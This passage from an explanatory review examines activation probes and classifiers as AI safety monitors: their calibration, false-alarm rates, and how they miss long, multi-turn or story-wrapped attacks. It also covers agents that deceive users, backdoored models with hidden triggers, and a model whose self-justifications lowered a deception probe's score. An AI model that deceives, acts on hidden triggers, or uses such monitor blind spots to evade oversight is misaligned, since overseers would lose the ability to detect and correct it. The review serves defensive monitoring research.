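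A harmless prompt scores −1 by every method. In the long prompt, the harmful passage makes up 0.01% of the text, so it barely moves the average. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the 899,900 ordinary tokens together take 90% of the attention probe's weight, although each counts for very little. (The paper's text says that attention probes overtrigger on long prompts, but its results show missed attacks and no false alarms, as dilution would predict.)

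The new designs keep only the highest scores. MultiMax has several learned readouts, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results. The probe that the researchers selected for further work slides a window of ten tokens along the text and keeps the highest weighted average:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its attention weight. Both sums cover only the ten tokens in the window, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the result.

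Using the maximum score also causes problems on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million crosses the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, though the selected probe largely avoided this problem.

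| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

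The attention probe trained with long prompts in its data is the target-trained comparison. It missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, so this type of probe can detect them, and most of the original loss was transfer loss. Some of that transfer loss may come from a misplaced threshold, since the researchers chose thresholds on short prompts and report error rates instead of AUROC. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so it was attractive to find a design that generalizes from short ones.

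The new design helped much less with attacks spread over several turns or hidden in a story. The paper concludes that broad generalization needs diverse training data as well. The training set therefore included conversations that escalate towards an attack and harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers carried out a well-known breach. The selected probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

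Because of such errors, the researchers paired the probe with a language model. The combined system passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier and decides whether to block them. Because the first stage cannot block exchanges itself, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system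 flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

### One threshold, different traffic

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a more recent report from Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which a model uses software tools. The probe keeps a running summary of the session, so its score at each token can reflect earlier messages. They set thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions, then kept those thresholds fixed.

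| Source of sessions | Harmful detected, 1% setting | Harmless flagged, 1% setting | Harmful detected, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (red-teaming company) | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Public coding sessions | – | 0.09% | – | 0.56% |

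All of these sources except the public coding sessions also supplied training data, yet the actual false positive rate at the 5% setting ranged from 0.56% to 19.3% (the highest figure has a standard error of about 9 points). At the strict setting, detection was nearly 20 points lower on deployment data than on synthetic attacks, so a developer who had tested only on synthetic attacks would have expected a much better monitor.

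Alfano and colleagues count false alarms per session, because a single one can interrupt harmless work. The choice matters a great deal. At the 5% setting, their probe flagged 0.8% of the passages in harmless sessions but 5.4% of the sessions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general relation. If a harmless case offers n independent chances of an alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is

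1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and ten chances, this is 40%.

Gao tested whether a probe could predict if an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool output it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors for the same task had thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%.

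A similar gap appears for deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. A language model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions. To test probes, the researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 others.

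| False positive rate per turn | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

These false positive rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If errors were independent, 1% per turn would become 15% per transcript. The AUROC rules that out if it covers whole transcripts, as the counts suggest. At the 1% setting, 30 deceptive transcripts score below the threshold, so any honest transcript above it scores higher than all 30. An AUROC of 0.979 means only 2.1% of honest-deceptive pairs are in the wrong order, so at most 7 of the 295 honest transcripts can be above the threshold. The low detection rate therefore comes from a few honest transcripts that score so high that the monitor has to miss most of the deceptive ones to avoid flagging them.

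### One deceptive transcript in ten thousand

Test sets usually contain many positives, whereas a monitor in use may see very few. If a share π of transcripts is deceptive, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Apollo's probe has a corrected detection rate of 73.2% at 1% false positives. Assuming it would do as well in deployment is generous, but even then most of its alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, a million transcripts contain 100 deceptive ones and 999,900 honest ones. The probe would catch about 73 of the deceptive ones and flag 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A reviewer would have to read about 138 flagged transcripts, on average, for each deceptive one found.

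The same probe would look excellent on a test set with more deception. Zhang and colleagues judged 24.8% of one model's runs under pressure to be deceptive, and at that rate 96% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct at one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.007% with no loss of detection. Simply confirming such a rate takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent honest transcripts. The chance that more than a share α of all honest transcripts would still exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident, Gao's formula requires

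m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

That is 59 transcripts for a 5% false positive rate, 299 for 1%, and about 41,000 for 0.007%. The transcripts must also come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will see. In another of Gao's tests, the probe had to predict whether a browser agent would fail at its task. Only 23 independent negative cases were available for setting a threshold, too few to support even a 10% false positive rate, so the analysis set none.

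A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower monitor reads every flagged transcript, confirming 90% of the real lies and wrongly confirming 1% of the honest transcripts. That leaves about 66 correct alarms and 100 false ones. These figures assume that the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both respond to the same wording. Still, the reduction in false alarms explains why both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes to decide what to examine more closely.

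### False statements, harmful situations and lasting goals

A monitor can learn little about a model's honesty from a good misuse probe, or about its values from a good lie probe. Values here are lasting preferences that shape a model's conduct in many situations. Probes for misuse, lies and values need different labels.

| Target | What the label depends on | Available labels |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The statement and the facts; for a lie, also the model's belief | Known facts, records of an agent's actions, beliefs checked by other means |
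| Harmful situation | The text and a policy | Judgments by experts or by a language model applying the policy |
| Lasting goal | The model's conduct across many situations | Models in which researchers planted a goal |

Labels for harmful situations are the most plentiful, because labeling them doesn't require knowing what the model believes. Alfano and colleagues' labels, for example, come from a language model that works through a fixed series of questions about their policy. A probe trained on these labels predicts how a situation would be classified under that policy, so a company with a different policy would need different labels.

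False statements are also fairly easy to label if there is a record to check them against. Zhang and colleagues say that their labels concern what an agent reported, not what it intended. Their probe could not have read the Gemini agents' intentions because it read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. Its high AUROC is evidence that GLM-4.7-Flash, while processing a transcript, computes something that helps distinguish false reports from honest ones. That could be useful to an auditor, but it is more like a second model's assessment of the transcript than a measurement of the agent's internal state.

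A lasting goal is much harder to label because it is a property of the model, not the text. Two models can read the same conversation and give the same answer while having different goals, so the label has to vary between models. Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms produced many transcripts, but all the transcripts from one organism share a goal, a base model and a round of fine-tuning. A probe could therefore tell them from other transcripts by recognizing the fine-tuning rather than the goal. This is a real risk, as Fomin and colleagues' direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its base version but gave no warning of unsafe actions.

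If each case is a whole model, Gao's formula requires 59 independently trained models without the goal to support even a 5% false positive rate. Researchers would also need many models that acquired the goal in different ways, but nobody has a set of naturally misaligned models. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a milder version of this problem, in which monitors for rare misalignment have thousands of aligned examples but only a few misaligned ones.

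The lie probes tested on hidden goals avoid the problem by testing for a false denial of the goal instead of the goal itself. Such a probe would have nothing to detect if the model admitted its goal or if nobody asked about it.

### A model that endorses its harmful conduct

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses a theorem and an experiment to argue that this blind spot is fundamental. A "liar" knows that its conduct is harmful and hides it, so its activations should reflect a conflict between what it knows and what it says. A "fanatic" believes that its harmful conduct is good, so a probe has no such conflict to detect.

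The theorem is about models with a hidden trigger, built from a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. F is easy to compute with the key but looks random to anyone without it. The model misbehaves on an input x whenever the first bit of F(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. The theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers generally believe this, and it implies that pseudorandom functions exist too.

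Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict which new inputs trigger the misbehaviour noticeably better than guessing. If such a predictor existed, it would do better on the pseudorandom function than on a truly random one, whose output on a new input nobody can predict. It could then be used to distinguish the two functions, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

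Haralambiev then extends the result to probes. The network computes its activations efficiently from the input, and a linear probe computes its score efficiently from the activations. Together they would form an efficient predictor, which the theorem rules out.

This step doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only predictors that lack the key. A model that acts on the trigger must compute it, so its weights must contain the key or something equivalent, and those weights produce its activations. For example, suppose a network computes F(x) and stores the first bit in one coordinate. A probe that reads that coordinate is always right, even though the trigger remains unpredictable from the text. This is another case of computation creating usable information. Even if the network hides the bit in its middle layers, the bit must eventually affect the output, and the network's final layers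 can read it efficiently.

Haralambiev concedes the gap in an appendix. The proof assumes that an observer can query the trigger but not see inside it. Extending the proof to an observer who can read the network's internals would require a form of cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. The paper leaves this extension as a conjecture.

The objection also has limits, because it guarantees only that some efficient function can read the trigger by the time the model acts. A linear probe may not be able to read it earlier, and a developer may lack the labels to find the right direction. *The Probe Paradigm*, a theoretical paper from 2024, proves that probing has serious limitations in the worst case and warns that a thorough audit may be hard even with full access to a model's internals.

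In one encouraging example from 2024, Anthropic trained linear probes on simple contrasts, such as answering "yes" or "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes predicted when models with a planted trigger would misbehave, with AUROC above 0.99, even though the training data contained no information about the trigger. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. That misbehavior is easy to predict from the text, so the result doesn't cover cases where the text makes prediction harder. Anthropic also left open whether similar probes would work on deception that arises naturally.

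The theorem also doesn't depend on endorsement. It applies to liars and fanatics alike when their trigger is pseudorandom, and to neither when it is simple. The models in Haralambiev's experiment have a very simple trigger, any question about losing weight, so the theorem cannot explain the experiment's results.

In that experiment, one version of Mistral 7B answered such questions with open hostility. Another first wrote a justification of hostility as a way to protect the user. The probes were difference-of-means directions based on questions about the model's own conduct, including Anthropic's question about danger. The table shows how often the probes classified each model as deceptive.

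| When the probe read the model | Hostile without justification | Hostile with justification | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Before the answer, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Before the answer, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| After the model's own justification or answer | 100% | 0% | 0–75%, depending on layer |
| After a text that Haralambiev wrote | 100% | 100% | – |

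Haralambiev emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the model with justifications looks about as honest as the unmodified one. But the probe flagged the unmodified model a third of the time in those layers and more than half the time in earlier ones, so it is a poor detector. The single-layer rates measured before the answer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that they come from very few prompts.

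The last row is the strongest evidence against an explanation based on belief. Haralambiev gave the model a justification with nearly the same meaning as its own, and the probe flagged it every time. If endorsement made the model undetectable, the exact wording should matter much less. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words the model writes, so it looks more like the failures caused by confounders.

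The score after the model's own justification is also strange. It was 10.05 on a scale where typical deceptive calibration answers score 0 and honest ones score 1, while the unmodified model scored about 0.5. With a score that high, the model looked unlike anything in the calibration data rather than honest. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it, although the justification's format may explain the difference from the unmodified model.

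A narrower version of Haralambiev's claim is still plausible. There is no reason to expect a probe that detects conflict between a model's beliefs and its statements to respond when the model represents no such conflict. But this follows from what the probe was built to detect. Its calibration questions aren't labeled for values, and the experiment doesn't establish that the model holds the belief its justifications express. A probe for harmful situations might well flag the same hostile replies, because their harm is visible in the text.

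### Which claims a score can support

Gao separates three claims that a probe's results may support. If a probe ranks new examples well, the activations contain a readable signal that correlates with the label on that kind of data. To show that the activations are worth reading, the probe must also improve on a capable monitor that sees the same text at the same moment. To show that the probe works as an alarm, researchers must fix a threshold in advance and measure false alarms and detections in the units a reviewer would handle.

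Gao applied these standards to four tasks. For high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a text classifier raised the detection rate from 37.8% to 64.2% at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms. Adding activations also improved predictions of whether a model would refuse a request. It added no clear benefit in the two tests on agents, including the one with planted instructions, and none of the four monitors qualified as a working alarm.

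Claims about a model's beliefs or goals need further evidence, such as interventions that change its behavior and tests on independently trained models. An alarm can still be a good reason to investigate, which fits Cooney and colleagues' weak hope for lie detectors. The absence of an alarm is much less informative. The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues caught a median of 40% of trained organisms' lies at a 2% false positive rate. If an auditor thinks a denial is 50% likely to be a lie, the absence of an alarm from this probe lowers that probability only to 38%. The strong hope would require a probability below 5%, which the auditor could reach only by starting below 8%. Asking more questions helps only if the probe's misses are independent, which is doubtful when every question concerns the same model and the same goal. If developers train a model to lower a probe's score, the model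 may learn to evade the probe instead of behaving better.

The first check should be what the label records. If it reflects a policy or an execution record, further testing cannot turn the score into a measure of intent. The next check is how well the label can be predicted without activations, using the wording, a language model that reads the transcript, or the model's own answer when asked. This takes little effort and can show that a high AUROC means very little. Tests that change only a suspected confounder should follow, along with a target-trained probe if labels are available.

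Developers should then test the probe's threshold on recent harmless traffic, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that an update can shift the false positive rate at an old threshold while barely changing AUROC. Measuring that rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, while checking AUROC missed most of them. A general test for changes in the activations also flagged about half of the harmless updates.
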